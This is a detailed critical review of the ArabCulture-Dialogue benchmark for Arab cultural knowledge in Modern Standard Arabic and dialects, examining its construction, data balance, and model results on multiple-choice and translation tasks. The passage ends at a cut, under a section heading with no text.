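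In a final check, the team inspected 30 dialogues in MSA and 30 in dialect for each country, without the annotators who had worked on them. They checked that the three replies were similar in style, that the correct reply kept the key information from ArabCulture, that each reply made sense as a response, and that the MSA and dialect versions matched. Almost all passed, and the researchers report minor problems in "only one or two samples", probably meaning one or two per country. That would be 2% to 3% of the dialogues inspected. At that rate, about 115 to 230 of the full set of 6,942 would have minor problems.

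This result matters more than the earlier checks, because the annotators rewrote the replies after reviewing each other's work. The researchers describe no second full review, so most of the rewritten replies may have entered the final dataset without anyone else checking them. None of the four criteria directly measures whether the dialect sounds authentic, though the earlier review covered that for the translations. The researchers thank two people outside the team for helping to check some of the Yemeni translations, but do not say who judged the other dialects.

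The published wedding dialogue contains a small error. It lists the answer as A under the MSA version and C under the Emirati version, although the replies are in the same order. This looks like a misprint in the illustration, because the best models could not have scored about 94% on the dialect half if its answer key were often wrong.

### Size and balance

The finished benchmark has 3,471 dialogues in MSA and the same 3,471 in dialect, with 343,804 words in total. A dialogue averages about six turns and 50 words. The word count seems to include the speakers' names, since six turns of about seven words each make roughly 44. In the paper's examples, people speak five times and the sixth turn is blank for the model to fill. Such short conversations leave little room for a misunderstanding, a joke or a change of subject.

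The dialogues cover the same 12 topics and 54 subtopics as ArabCulture. Food is the largest topic, with 724 dialogues, followed by daily activities with 520 and holidays with 461. Agriculture has only 107. Al Kautsar and colleagues left out 11 of ArabCulture's questions, all Tunisian, and do not explain why.

Every country has between 239 and 290 dialogues, so the overall balance is good. The 1,390 country-specific dialogues are spread much less evenly:

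| Country | Dialogues | Country-specific | Share | Share in ArabCulture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | 273 | 206 | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Egypt | 265 | 197 | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Tunisia | 250 | 164 | 65.6% | 31.8% |
| Sudan | 256 | 144 | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 283 | 105 | 37.1% | 35.3% |
| Morocco | 276 | 103 | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Libya | 239 | 100 | 41.8% | 33.1% |
| Lebanon | 255 | 99 | 38.8% | 38.8% |
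| Saudi Arabia | 261 | 98 | 37.5% | 36.4% |
| Algeria | 271 | 81 | 29.9% | 27.3% |
| Syria | 279 | 47 | 16.8% | 16.5% |
| Palestine | 273 | 29 | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| Jordan | 290 | 17 | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Yemen, Egypt, Tunisia and Sudan account for just over half of the country-specific dialogues. A model that is accurate on Yemeni and Egyptian customs will therefore score higher on this part than one that is equally accurate on Jordanian and Syrian customs. Scores for single countries can also be misleading. Jordan has only 17 such dialogues, so one more correct answer raises a model's score for that country by almost six percentage points.

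ArabCulture's uneven labelling of country-specific customs carried over to the dialogues, and most of the shares match. For Tunisia, however, about 83 questions had the country-specific label in 2025, while 164 dialogues had it a year later. Libya's number rose from about 79 to 100. Someone must have changed the labels, but Al Kautsar and colleagues say only that the dataset marks country-specific customs and don't mention any relabelling. Comparisons between the two benchmarks on country-specific customs are therefore unreliable for Tunisia and, to a lesser extent, for North Africa as a whole.

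The share of country-specific dialogues also varies by topic. It is about 70% for art and for idioms, but under 20% for death and for family relationships. If a model does badly on country-specific customs, some of the difficulty may therefore come from the topics rather than from how local the customs are.

### Translated dialect

Al Kautsar and colleagues concede that the MSA drafts influenced the translators, despite the instruction to write natural speech. Signs of "translationese", the slightly foreign style that a text picks up from its original, remain in some of the dialogues. The opening question of the wedding dialogue shows how this can happen:

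- MSA: كيف كانت أجواء الحفل البارحة يا عبيد؟
- Emirati: كيف كانت أجواء العرس أمس يا عبيد؟

Both lines ask Obeid how the atmosphere was yesterday, at "the party" in MSA and at "the wedding" in Emirati. The translator changed only the words for the event and for "yesterday". Every word of the Emirati line is also correct MSA. An Emirati might well say it, with an Emirati pronunciation, but someone writing without an MSA line to translate could have asked the question in many other ways.

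Automatic ALDi scores also suggest that the dialect half contains a good deal of MSA. The human translations average 0.61, where 1 is fully dialectal, with a spread of about 0.3 either way, so some lines are thoroughly dialectal and others are close to MSA. Real speech mixes the two as well, so a score below 1 is not a fault in itself. But a translator working from an MSA draft can miss features of real speech, such as the French words that friends in Algiers or Tunis often use, because nothing in the draft prompts them.

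The translators seem to have differed in how freely they worked. The Syrian dialogues shrank from an average of 49.4 words in MSA to 43.4 in dialect, a drop of 12%. The Jordanian ones shrank by only 1%, from 50.8 to 50.2. Syrian and Jordanian Arabic are closely related, so the dialects are unlikely to explain the difference. The Syrian translators may have cut more, or they may more often have attached short words to the word that follows.

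When two people represent a country, their dialogues may reflect the speech of only one city or region. The researchers do not say where in each country the annotators came from. If both Yemenis grew up in Sanaa, ArabCulture-Dialogue tests the speech of Sanaa under the label "Yemeni", and a model that writes good Arabic from Aden could differ from the reference for that reason. The travel phrases that Sallouh and colleagues used are labeled with the names of 25 cities, so it is much clearer whose speech they represent.

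These limits probably make the dialect half of the multiple-choice task somewhat easier than real conversation. A model that can follow a tidy translation of an MSA text may still struggle with casual messages between relatives. In the other two tasks, where the model has to write, the limits could raise or lower scores, because leftover MSA makes the reference translations easier to match while an annotator's personal habits make them harder.

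### Who wrote the conversations

News reports about the benchmark in August 2026 left out the AI model's role. The National reported in *UAE's MBZUAI leads project to help AI understand Arab culture* (2026) that the team recruited 26 native speakers "to engage in conversation". Ata wrote in Gulf News, in *UAE researchers develop first benchmark for AI across 13 Arab dialects*, that the team recruited them to create authentic conversations. Readers would think the dialogues were transcripts of people talking. MBZUAI had been more accurate in July, when it wrote that OpenAI's models drafted the first versions and native speakers did everything after that. In their ethics statement, Al Kautsar and colleagues describe the annotators' work as "refining existing content rather than creating data from scratch".

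The dialogues can sound like drafts that a machine wrote to explain a culture to outsiders. In its account of the wedding, MBZUAI describes the person asking about the incense as a friend from abroad, which would explain why he asks. But in the dialogue itself, Saeed speaks native Emirati, as Obeid does, yet has to ask what an incense burner is for. In a Syrian dialogue that the researchers print, one friend tells another that their society has traditions connected with gifts of this kind, which two Syrians would have little reason to say to each other. The task may be part of the reason. Somebody has to raise the custom without naming it, because naming it would give away the answer, so the speakers talk vaguely about "customs" and "traditions" that they both know.

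It is also unclear which model wrote the drafts. In both versions of the paper, the main text names GPT-4o, but the caption to the diagram of the process names GPT-5. GPT-5 was one of the twelve models tested and also graded the others' writing, so if it wrote the drafts, it helped create the test too. GPT-4o would be a better choice, though it comes from the same company and may share some of GPT-5's phrasing.

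This is probably a minor problem for the multiple-choice task. The right answers came from people, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no part in the drafting, did about as well as GPT-5. The problem is more likely to matter for translation, since GPT-5 may more easily match MSA sentences that an OpenAI model first drafted.

Other Arabic benchmarks have relied on machines at least as much. *Shawarma Chats* (Zeinalipour, Saad and colleagues, 2025) presents 30,000 six-turn conversations in MSA, Egyptian and Maghrebi Arabic, based on Wikipedia. Five AI models wrote 1,500 trial dialogues, and native speakers judged these to find the best model. Mousi and colleagues used machine translation for the dialect text of AraDiCE. In ArabCulture-Dialogue, people wrote the dialect versions, so the machine's influence on them is indirect. A native speaker revised every draft, and another reviewed every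 translation.

Light editing by the annotators would have left more traces of machine writing in the dialogues than heavy rewriting. Al Kautsar and colleagues call the result "fully human-curated", but they do not report how much of the drafts' wording survived. If they kept the original drafts, they could measure this by comparing them with the published MSA dialogues.

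## Choosing the culturally right reply

In the multiple-choice task, a model reads a conversation whose last line is blank and picks one of three replies to fill it. Al Kautsar and colleagues wrote the instructions in English and kept only the conversation and replies in Arabic, because Sadallah and colleagues had found that models scored higher with English instructions. They told each model to act as a professional Arab who can reason about Arab culture, and to answer only with A, B or C.

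Every model answered all 3,471 questions in MSA and again in dialect. The researchers repeated both runs with the region named in the instructions, and then with both the region and the country named.

### The twelve models and their scores

Besides ALLaM, Fanar and two versions of Jais, the Arabic-centric models are Hala-9B from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, SILMA-9B-Instruct from the company SILMA AI, and Command R7B Arabic from the Canadian company Cohere. The three multilingual models are Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. These are the scores with no place named:

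| Model | Type | MSA | Dialect | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 94.3% | 94.8% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 94.2% | 93.9% | −0.3 |
| SILMA-9B-Instruct | Arabic-centric | 78.3% | 71.6% | −6.7 |
| Hala-9B | Arabic-centric | 77.9% | 73.3% | −4.6 |
| Jais-2-8B-Chat | Arabic-centric | 74.0% | 71.0% | −3.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Multilingual | 67.1% | 60.9% | −6.2 |
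| Jais-Adapted-7B-Chat | Arabic-centric | 55.4% | 49.8% | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Multilingual | 45.6% | 41.2% | −4.4 |
| ALLaM-7B-Instruct | Arabic-centric | 41.8% | 39.8% | −2.0 |
| Fanar-1-9B | Arabic-centric | 39.1% | 35.0% | −4.1 |
| Command R7B Arabic | Arabic-centric | 35.5% | 34.2% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Multilingual | 35.4% | 35.4% | 0.0 |
| Random guessing | | 33.3% | 33.3% | |

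Al Kautsar and colleagues write that Arabic-centric models outperform multilingual ones of similar size. This is true of the three best Arabic-centric models, but the other four scored lower than Gemma 2, a multilingual model.

GPT-5 got about 17 more questions right in dialect than in MSA, although the paper's abstract states that models do worse in dialect on all three tasks, and MBZUAI reported that "every model tested" does worse. An appendix more accurately describes the two closed models as performing comparably in both.

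GPT-5's small lead in dialect means little either. The usual sampling error for a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here comes to

√(0.945 × 0.055 / 3,471) ≈ 0.004

With another 3,471 questions of the same kind, GPT-5's score would typically differ by about 0.4 points through chance alone. The difference between two such scores would have an error of about 0.55 points if they were independent, but they are not quite independent because the MSA and dialect versions contain the same questions. A more precise test would count the questions that GPT-5 got right in only one version, which the paper doesn't report. If there were 100 of those, chance would typically give one version a surplus of about 10, and a surplus of 17 would not be unusual. When the researchers named the region and country, the order reversed, with 95.3% in MSA and 94.8% in dialect.

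Gemini showed a slightly larger gap in that last condition, scoring 95.0% in MSA against 93.9% in dialect, so it may have a small real weakness in dialect. Seven of the ten open models were clearly weaker in dialect, losing between three and seven points, well beyond sampling error. The other three, ALLaM, Command R7B Arabic and Qwen3, scored so close to chance in MSA that their scores had little room to fall.

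Guessing also makes the losses look smaller. Corrected for lucky guesses, SILMA's score is about 67% in MSA and 57% in dialect, a loss of ten points instead of the uncorrected seven.

### How an answer becomes a score

Al Kautsar and colleagues counted the option with the highest probability as the model's choice. They probably compared the probabilities of the option letters rather than the full replies, since the instructions call for a letter, but they don't say which. The model writes nothing, and the result is the same on every run, so the researchers ran each test once and give no margin of error.

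ArabCulture-Dialogue describes no other method for the two closed models, GPT-5 and Gemini, but GPT-5 probably could not be scored by likelihood. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes the error message they got when requesting token probabilities from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." GPT-5 therefore probably wrote out its answer letter, as GPT-4o had done for Sadallah and colleagues. Gemini could have been scored by likelihood, since Google had opened its probabilities to some developers in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*).

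The paper also gives GPT-5's reasoning level as "normal", which probably means medium, since OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists the levels as minimal, low, medium and high. At that level, GPT-5 can reason about the conversation before choosing a letter, while the open models had to choose immediately. Its 16-point lead over SILMA in MSA may therefore come partly from the extra reasoning, as well as from its size and training. Answers written after reasoning can also vary between runs, which is another reason to ignore a half-point difference.

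### Hard customs and hard dialects

The MSA and dialect halves of the benchmark contain the same customs, so comparing a model's scores on them gives a rough idea of where it has trouble. A low score in MSA suggests that the model is unfamiliar with the customs, and a drop from MSA to dialect suggests trouble with the dialect.

Al Kautsar and colleagues give scores by country for Gemma 2 and Hala, which they chose as the strongest multilingual and Arabic-centric models. The figures match the overall results of the run in which they named the region and country. The table has Hala's scores on country-specific dialogues, and its last column gives the change when shared customs are included as well:

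| Country | Country-specific dialogues | MSA | Dialect | Change (points) | Change, all dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 105 | 65.7% | 66.7% | +1.0 | −2 |
| Yemen | 206 | 67.5% | 62.1% | −5.4 | −6 |
| Tunisia | 164 | 68.9% | 57.3% | −11.6 | −11 |
| Algeria | 81 | 71.6% | 60.5% | −11.1 | −5 |
| Syria | 47 | 72.3% | 70.2% | −2.1 | −7 |
| Sudan | 144 | 74.3% | 66.0% | −8.3 | −10 |
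| Lebanon | 99 | 75.8% | 66.7% | −9.1 | −6 |
| Libya | 100 | 79.0% | 78.0% | −1.0 | −8 |
| Egypt | 197 | 80.2% | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 98 | 84.7% | 82.7% | −2.0 | −1 |
| Morocco | 103 | 85.4% | 73.8% | −11.6 | −9 |
| Jordan | 17 | 88.2% | 82.4% | −5.8 | −4 |
| Palestine | 29 | 89.7% | 82.8% | −6.9 | −4 |

Hala got about a third of the questions on Emirati customs wrong in both MSA and dialect. Its score was one point higher in dialect, a difference of a single question, so the dialect was not the obstacle. By contrast, it did well on Moroccan customs in MSA but got 12 fewer of the 103 questions right in Moroccan Arabic. On Tunisian customs, it scored low in MSA and got 19 fewer questions right in dialect.

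Gemma 2 showed the same pattern, so it is less likely to be specific to one model. In dialect, its score fell from 55.2% to 53.3% on Emirati customs and from 72.8% to 48.5% on Moroccan ones. The two models differed on Egyptian customs, where Gemma's score fell ten points in dialect and Hala's fell two. Hala's additional training in Arabic may explain the difference.

Emirati customs seem to be hard mainly for smaller models, and are probably not obscure. GPT-4o correctly answered 93.0% of the country-specific Emirati questions in the original ArabCulture, one of its best results. Its weakest country was Tunisia, at 75.9%.

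Al Kautsar and colleagues call North Africa the hardest region and attribute this to its complex and diverse dialects and customs. Their results support, at most, the part about dialects. In MSA, Hala scored 75.5% on North Africa's country-specific customs and 71.2% on the Gulf's. North Africa came last only in dialect, with 66.3% against the Gulf's 68.2%, a difference within sampling error. On shared customs in MSA, North Africa was Hala's best region.

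Scores for single countries need caution, especially Jordan's. The researchers suggest that Jordanian cultural cues may be easier to infer, but Hala's country-specific scores for Jordan rest on only 17 questions, of which it got 15 right in MSA and 14 in dialect. A true ability anywhere from about 66% to 97% could easily produce the MSA result. The 273 Jordanian dialogues about shared customs are better evidence, and Hala got 92.3% of them right in MSA. For Libya, Hala's score on country-specific dialogues hardly fell in dialect, but its score on shared ones fell by 12 points, and nothing about Libyan Arabic explains why it would make only the shared customs harder. The last column of the table is therefore a better guide to how hard each dialect was. By that measure, Hala had the most trouble with Tunisia, Sudan and Morocco.

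Both models did poorly on food. In dialect, Hala got 61.1% of the country-specific food questions right and 72.0% of the shared ones. The wrong options are often real dishes that people in the country also eat, as with the toppings for koshari, so common sense seldom rules them out. Al Kautsar and colleagues also count death among the hardest topics and suggest that models struggle with sensitive norms. Gemma 2's results fit that explanation, but Hala scored above its average on country-specific death customs, with 76.2% in MSA and 73.8% in dialect.

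Hala showed no dialect penalty on idioms, answering 90 of the 118 idiom dialogues correctly in each version. An idiom may be easier to recognise in the dialect it comes from, which could offset the difficulty of the surrounding conversation. But Gemma 2 answered eight fewer idiom questions correctly in dialect, so the effect is uncertain.

### Naming the country

Accuracy generally rose when the researchers named the region and country. Al Kautsar has said that the models already have the cultural knowledge and sometimes need only a little guidance, and MBZUAI called the rise "a sign that the knowledge is in there". The effect varied enormously between models:

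| Model | MSA, no place named | MSA, country named | Change in MSA (points) | Change in dialect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-1-9B | 39.1% | 61.8% | +22.7 | +18.4 |
| ALLaM-7B-Instruct | 41.8% | 50.6% | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Hala-9B | 77.9% | 82.0% | +4.1 | +3.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 67.1% | 71.0% | +3.9 | +3.4 |
| Jais-2-8B-Chat | 74.0% | 76.6% | +2.6 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 38.0% | +2.6 | +1.4 |
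| Command R7B Arabic | 35.5% | 37.5% | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.6% | 47.3% | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 95.3% | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 95.0% | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| SILMA-9B-Instruct | 78.3% | 78.4% | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Jais-Adapted-7B-Chat | 55.4% | 53.1% | −2.3 | −2.9 |

A model may score better when the country is named because the question was incomplete without it, rather than because the model had trouble recalling what it knew. Suppose two friends discuss, in MSA, what a family serves after a funeral, and the three possible replies describe dishes from Egypt, Syria and Morocco. Even someone who knew all three customs could not choose the right reply without knowing where the friends live.

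If that is part of the explanation, naming the country should help less in dialect, which already indicates where the speaker is from. A speaker who uses *dāba* for "now" is very likely Moroccan. The scores fit this idea, since the change was more favourable in MSA than in dialect for 11 of the 12 models. For Llama, the exception, the two changes were almost equal. GPT-5 and Gemini gained about a point in MSA and nothing in dialect. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the individual differences are small and all the models answered the same questions. Some MSA dialogues may also indicate the country, since Sadallah and colleagues found unintended references to landmarks and national events in some of the original questions.

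Fanar's jump is far too large for this explanation alone. An incomplete question would have held back Hala and SILMA too, yet they scored nearly 80% without the country's name. Fanar clearly had more knowledge than its first score reflected, but it is less clear that the name helped it identify the right custom. If it had, Fanar should have gained most on customs specific to one country, but it gained 18 points on those and 26 on shared customs, where the country matters less. The extra line in the instructions may have improved Fanar's performance on the task in general, for reasons unrelated to culture.

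A simple control, such as naming the wrong country or adding an irrelevant line of the same length, would help settle this. If Fanar still improved, the improvement would have little to do with knowledge of the country. Al Kautsar and colleagues do not report such a control.

Hints did not help every model in the 2025 test either. When Sadallah and colleagues named the region and country, Qwen2.5-14B's score rose by about six points and Jais-v3-30B-Chat's fell by six. They also tried a much stronger hint with six models of up to 3 billion weights. They had GPT-4o write five factual sentences for each question, based on the question's opening sentence, topic and country, and added these to the instructions. The Llama models and most of the Qwen models improved, but the smallest Qwen model got worse and Gemma-2-2B did not change, which suggests that better recall alone would not help those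 two.

The claim that models already have the cultural knowledge holds for GPT-5 and Gemini, which needed no hint, and to some extent for Fanar, but not for the open models generally. Even with the country named, Hala missed a quarter of the country-specific customs in Modern Standard Arabic, and three models scored below 50%.

### Ignorance or trouble with the format

Four Arabic-centric or multilingual models scored below 40% in dialect, and the paper's conclusion describes some open models as close to random guessing. Al Kautsar and colleagues write that these scores may mean such models cannot reason about culture in dialogue, but add that "other confounding factors exist", without naming them. The most important confounding factor is probably the answer format.

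A model can have learned which reply is right and still give a wrong letter a higher probability. Suppose the right reply is C, and what the model has learned makes C three times as likely as A. But training has also biased it towards starting answers with A, which makes A five times as likely as C whatever the question. Combined, the two effects make A more likely than C by five to three, so the answer is scored as wrong.

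Qwen3 may have favored one answer letter. It scored 35.4% in both MSA and dialect. A model that nearly always picked the same letter would score about the same in both versions if the replies were in the same order, as they are in the wedding dialogue. Qwen3's scores on country-specific customs differ slightly between the versions, so it did not always pick the same letter. Qwen3 also normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, which this kind of scoring prevents.

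The comparison of Fanar with Hala is stronger evidence. In *HALA Technical Report*, Hammoud, Zbeeb and Ghanem (2025) describe making Hala-9B by training Fanar-1-9B-Instruct further on general English instructions and answers that they had translated into Arabic, then blending the result in equal parts with the original model. This training is unlikely to have taught the model much about Arab customs, yet Hala scored 77.9% on the MSA dialogues and Fanar 39.1%. But on six other Arabic benchmarks, Hala averaged 69.9% and Fanar 69.2%. Most of Hala's knowledge of Arab customs must therefore have been in Fanar already, and the further training probably made it better at answering in the form the test required.

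Al Kautsar and colleagues list the model as "Fanar-1-9B", without the word "Instruct", so they may have tested the base version. That version has not learned to follow instructions, which would make its difficulty with the format even easier to understand.

Hammoud and colleagues also tested other models that did badly on the dialogues. On the same six benchmarks, Command R7B Arabic averaged 65.6%, the base version of Qwen3-8B 64.9% and ALLaM 63.3%. On one of the six, the Arabic exam questions of ArabicMMLU, ALLaM scored 64.9% and Hala 65.6%. These models can handle Arabic multiple-choice questions when the set-up suits them, but this does not prove that they know the customs, because exams cover different knowledge.

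For ALLaM there is evidence about the customs too. Four of the open models had also taken the 2025 ArabCulture test, which contains the same customs in MSA and which Sadallah and colleagues also scored by the probability of each letter:

| Model | ArabCulture, 2025 | Dialogues in MSA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SILMA-9B-Instruct | 71.5% | 78.3% |
| ALLaM-7B-Instruct | 67.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 58.7% | 67.1% |
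| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.5% | 45.6% |

SILMA and Gemma 2 improved when the customs appeared in a conversation, and Llama barely changed. ALLaM lost 26 points. It probably understood the conversations, because it was the best open model at translating them. The wording of the instructions or the way the test presented the options seems to have caused most of the drop.

In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Almheiri, who also co-led the work on ArabCulture-Dialogue, Elbadry and colleagues found another sign that multiple-choice scores depend on more than knowledge. They gave models worked examples to improve their answers about Arab culture. Examples from Indonesia and the United States helped as much as Arab ones, or more. The researchers conclude that common sense about one culture transfers to another. But the foreign examples also show models how to answer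 a multiple-choice question, so practice with the format could explain at least part of the benefit.

Some low-scoring models may still not know Arab customs. Llama did poorly on both tests, and there is no better measurement of how well Command R7B Arabic and Qwen3 know the same customs. Two simple checks would help narrow the possible explanations: reporting how often each model chose each letter, and having the models write out their answers, which sharply raised one Jais model's score in the 2025 study.

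### Close to the ceiling

GPT-5 missed about 198 of the 3,471 questions in MSA and 180 in dialect. Some of these errors may come from faulty questions rather than gaps in its knowledge. The last quality check found few problems, none critical, but even a slightly odd reply can mislead a model that would otherwise answer correctly. There is no score for Arab readers, so nobody knows how far above 95% a well-informed person would get. People from each country could answer the questions that both closed models missed to separate the faulty ones from the hard ones, at a small fraction of the original cost.

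With scores near 95%, the task can hardly rank the strongest models. Two models would have to differ by about one point, or about 38 questions, for the gap to clearly exceed sampling error, and GPT-5 and Gemini were 0.1 points apart in MSA. A new model could gain at most five points, and part of that gain might come from matching mistakes in the answer key.

Questions about customs particular to one country leave more room for improvement. They make up 40% of the test but account for nearly two-thirds of GPT-5's errors in MSA, where it scored 90.8% on them and 96.6% on shared customs. MBZUAI wrote that these questions were harder for every model, but Command R7B Arabic did slightly better on them in MSA, with 36.6% against 34.8%. That is probably luck, since both scores are close to chance. A version of the test with only these 1,390 questions would be harder, though GPT-5 would still get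 more than 90% right.

The task is still useful for small open models because their scores range from chance to 82%. A developer who trains one on Tunisian text could use the task to check whether the gap between its MSA and dialect scores narrows, as long as the answer format stays the same and the model can handle that format.

A harder test for the strongest models would have them write a reply instead of choosing one of three, as Bhatti and Alam did with other Arabic cultural questions. Someone would then have to judge whether each reply is correct.

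## Translating between standard Arabic and a dialect

In the translation task, a model translates dialogues between MSA and a country's dialect, in both directions. Al Kautsar and colleagues tested eleven of their twelve models, leaving out Jais-2-8B-Chat without explanation. The researchers named the region and country in the instructions and asked each model to keep the meaning, tone and names, return only the translation, and leave unchanged any text already in the target variety. The models worked "zero-shot", with no worked examples and no extra training for the task.

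### Four ways to score a translation

BLEU measures how much wording a translation shares with a human one, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A program calculates the share of the translation's single words that also occur in the human version, then does the same for two-, three- and four-word sequences. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four shares, reduced if the translation is too short.

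Suppose the human version of "I want to go home now" in Syrian is أنا بدي روح عالبيت هلق, and a model writes أنا بدي روح عالبيت هلأ. The two lines sound the same and differ only in the spelling of the last word, *hallaʾ*. The model's line matches four of five words, three of four pairs, two of three three-word runs and one of two four-word runs:

BLEU = (4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2)^(1/4) = 0.2^(1/4) ≈ 0.67

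If the model also wrote *ʿa-l-bēt* ("to the house") as two words, ع البيت, no four-word run would match and the score would be 0. Researchers usually pool the counts from many lines, so one line has little effect on the overall score, but lost matches across many lines still lower it. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* reduced the problem by merging some variant letters before scoring. Merging letters would not have helped with *hallaʾ*, and Al Kautsar and colleagues do not mention any such step.

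BERTScore is more lenient because it gives partial credit for synonyms. A small language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The program pairs every word in the translation with the most similar word in the human version, does the same in reverse, and combines the average similarity from each direction. The model used here, multilingual BERT, was trained on Wikipedia, whose Arabic is MSA, so it probably matches dialect synonyms less well. The scores also fall in a narrow range, from 0.728 for the worst model to 0.879 for the best when translating into dialect.

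ALDi measures how far a text departs from MSA, without comparing it to the human translation. It doesn't distinguish between dialects, so a model asked for Egyptian Arabic would still score well if it wrote good Moroccan Arabic.

The fourth measure is a judge model, GPT-5, which grades each translation from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent). Its instructions, which Al Kautsar and colleagues print in full, call it "a very strict Arabic translation evaluator". They ask for five ratings:

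- adequacy, or whether the translation keeps the meaning
- fluency, or whether it is grammatical and natural
- register and variety, or whether it is in correct MSA or in the right dialect (called dialect correctness below when the target is a dialect)
- terminology and names
- overall quality

The judge receives the original, the model's translation, the region and the country, but not the human translation or the model's name. It gives the overall rating separately rather than averaging the other four.

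### Results in both directions

| Model | BLEU into MSA | BLEU into dialect | ALDi of dialect output | Overall rating into MSA | Overall rating into dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.434 | 0.276 | 0.61 | 4.773 | 4.530 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.430 | 0.273 | 0.67 | 4.654 | 4.188 |
| ALLaM-7B-Instruct | 0.405 | 0.196 | 0.46 | 4.079 | 3.408 |
| Command R7B Arabic | 0.310 | 0.152 | 0.40 | 3.342 | 2.995 |
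| Fanar-1-9B | 0.367 | 0.156 | 0.44 | 3.779 | 2.943 |
| Jais-Adapted-7B-Chat | 0.178 | 0.129 | 0.11 | 2.299 | 2.439 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.265 | 0.115 | 0.10 | 2.647 | 2.354 |
| Hala-9B | 0.315 | 0.122 | 0.06 | 3.422 | 1.764 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.319 | 0.071 | 0.53 | 3.128 | 1.495 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.242 | 0.058 | 0.51 | 2.468 | 1.342 |
| SILMA-9B-Instruct | 0.218 | 0.035 | 0.39 | 2.510 | 1.302 |
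| Human versions | | | 0.61 | 4.182 | 3.862 |

The open models rank very differently here than on the multiple-choice task. ALLaM, which scored not far above chance on that task, is the best open translator in both directions and comes close to the two closed models when translating into MSA. SILMA had the highest score of the open models on the MSA questions but comes last at translating into dialect, where its adequacy rating of 1.44 means that most of the meaning was lost. Part of SILMA's poor result may be due to formatting. Al Kautsar and colleagues noticed that models sometimes wrote extra text besides the translation, which would lower most of these scores, but they do not say which models did this.

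When asked for dialect, Hala wrote almost entirely in MSA. Its ALDi score was 0.06, and its rating for dialect correctness was 1.06, almost the lowest possible. Fanar, the model Hala was built on, scored 0.44 on ALDi, so Hala's further training on translated instructions probably strengthened its tendency to write formal Arabic.

Jais-Adapted seems to have copied much of its input. Its output scored 0.11 on ALDi when the target was dialect and 0.51 when the target was MSA, so it stayed close to the variety of the input. The judge rated its adequacy above 4 in both directions and its register around 1.5, as expected of copied text. The rule about returning text unchanged may have encouraged the copying.

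A model can score points on BLEU by copying the MSA text, because the MSA and dialect versions share many words. When translating into dialect, Jais-Adapted, Qwen3 and Hala all scored between 0.115 and 0.129 on BLEU while writing mostly MSA. Gemma 2 and Llama moved much further from MSA, with ALDi scores above 0.5, but scored below 0.08 on BLEU because what they wrote was mostly wrong. A BLEU score of about 0.12 is therefore a better baseline for this task than 0.

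### Egypt, Tunisia and Yemen

The results by country show how little a single BLEU score means without that zero point. In this table, Qwen3's score gives a rough idea of what a model earns by staying close to MSA:

| Country | GPT-5, BLEU into MSA | GPT-5, BLEU into dialect | Qwen3, BLEU into dialect | GPT-5, dialect correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.347 | 0.366 | 0.086 | 4.870 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.486 | 0.361 | 0.187 | 4.545 |
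| Saudi Arabia | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.154 | 4.638 |
| Palestine | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.105 | 4.781 |
| Sudan | 0.511 | 0.283 | 0.157 | 4.587 |
| Lebanon | 0.448 | 0.281 | 0.099 | 4.904 |
| Algeria | 0.360 | 0.269 | 0.064 | 4.721 |
| Morocco | 0.490 | 0.269 | 0.054 | 4.726 |
| Libya | 0.486 | 0.265 | 0.215 | 4.665 |
| Syria | 0.353 | 0.239 | 0.095 | 4.940 |
| Jordan | 0.545 | 0.233 | 0.100 | 4.820 |
| Yemen | 0.394 | 0.209 | 0.135 | 3.520 |
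| Tunisia | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.055 | 4.764 |

GPT-5 has almost the same BLEU score for Moroccan and Libyan. Its Moroccan score is five times Qwen3's, but its Libyan score is only 0.05 higher than Qwen3's and no better than ALLaM's. The Libyan translators probably kept more of the MSA wording, so a model could match their translations without writing much Libyan.

Tunisian has the lowest BLEU scores in both directions. The Tunisian versions may be further from their MSA originals than the other dialect versions are from theirs, either because the dialect is more distant from MSA or because the translators worked more freely. Poor Tunisian from GPT-5 would not explain both low scores, because it should lower only the score for translation into the dialect.

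Syria and Yemen have similar BLEU scores but are at opposite ends of the range for dialect correctness. GPT-5's Yemeni translations kept the meaning, with an adequacy rating of 4.93, but GPT-5 as judge found noticeable problems with the dialect. Either GPT-5 recognises Yemeni better than it writes it, or it tends to give low dialect ratings even to correct Yemeni. Its ratings of the human Yemeni translations would help settle this, but Al Kautsar and colleagues report ratings of the human translations only for all countries combined.

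ArabCulture-Dialogue also states that North Africa scores lowest for every type of model and on every measure. This is true of BLEU scores, and open models do especially badly on North African dialects. ALLaM scored 0.082 when translating into Moroccan, less than a third of GPT-5's score. But the judge's overall rating of GPT-5 was lowest for the Gulf, at 4.318 against 4.467 for North Africa, because the Gulf group includes Yemen.

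### How much of the gap between directions is real

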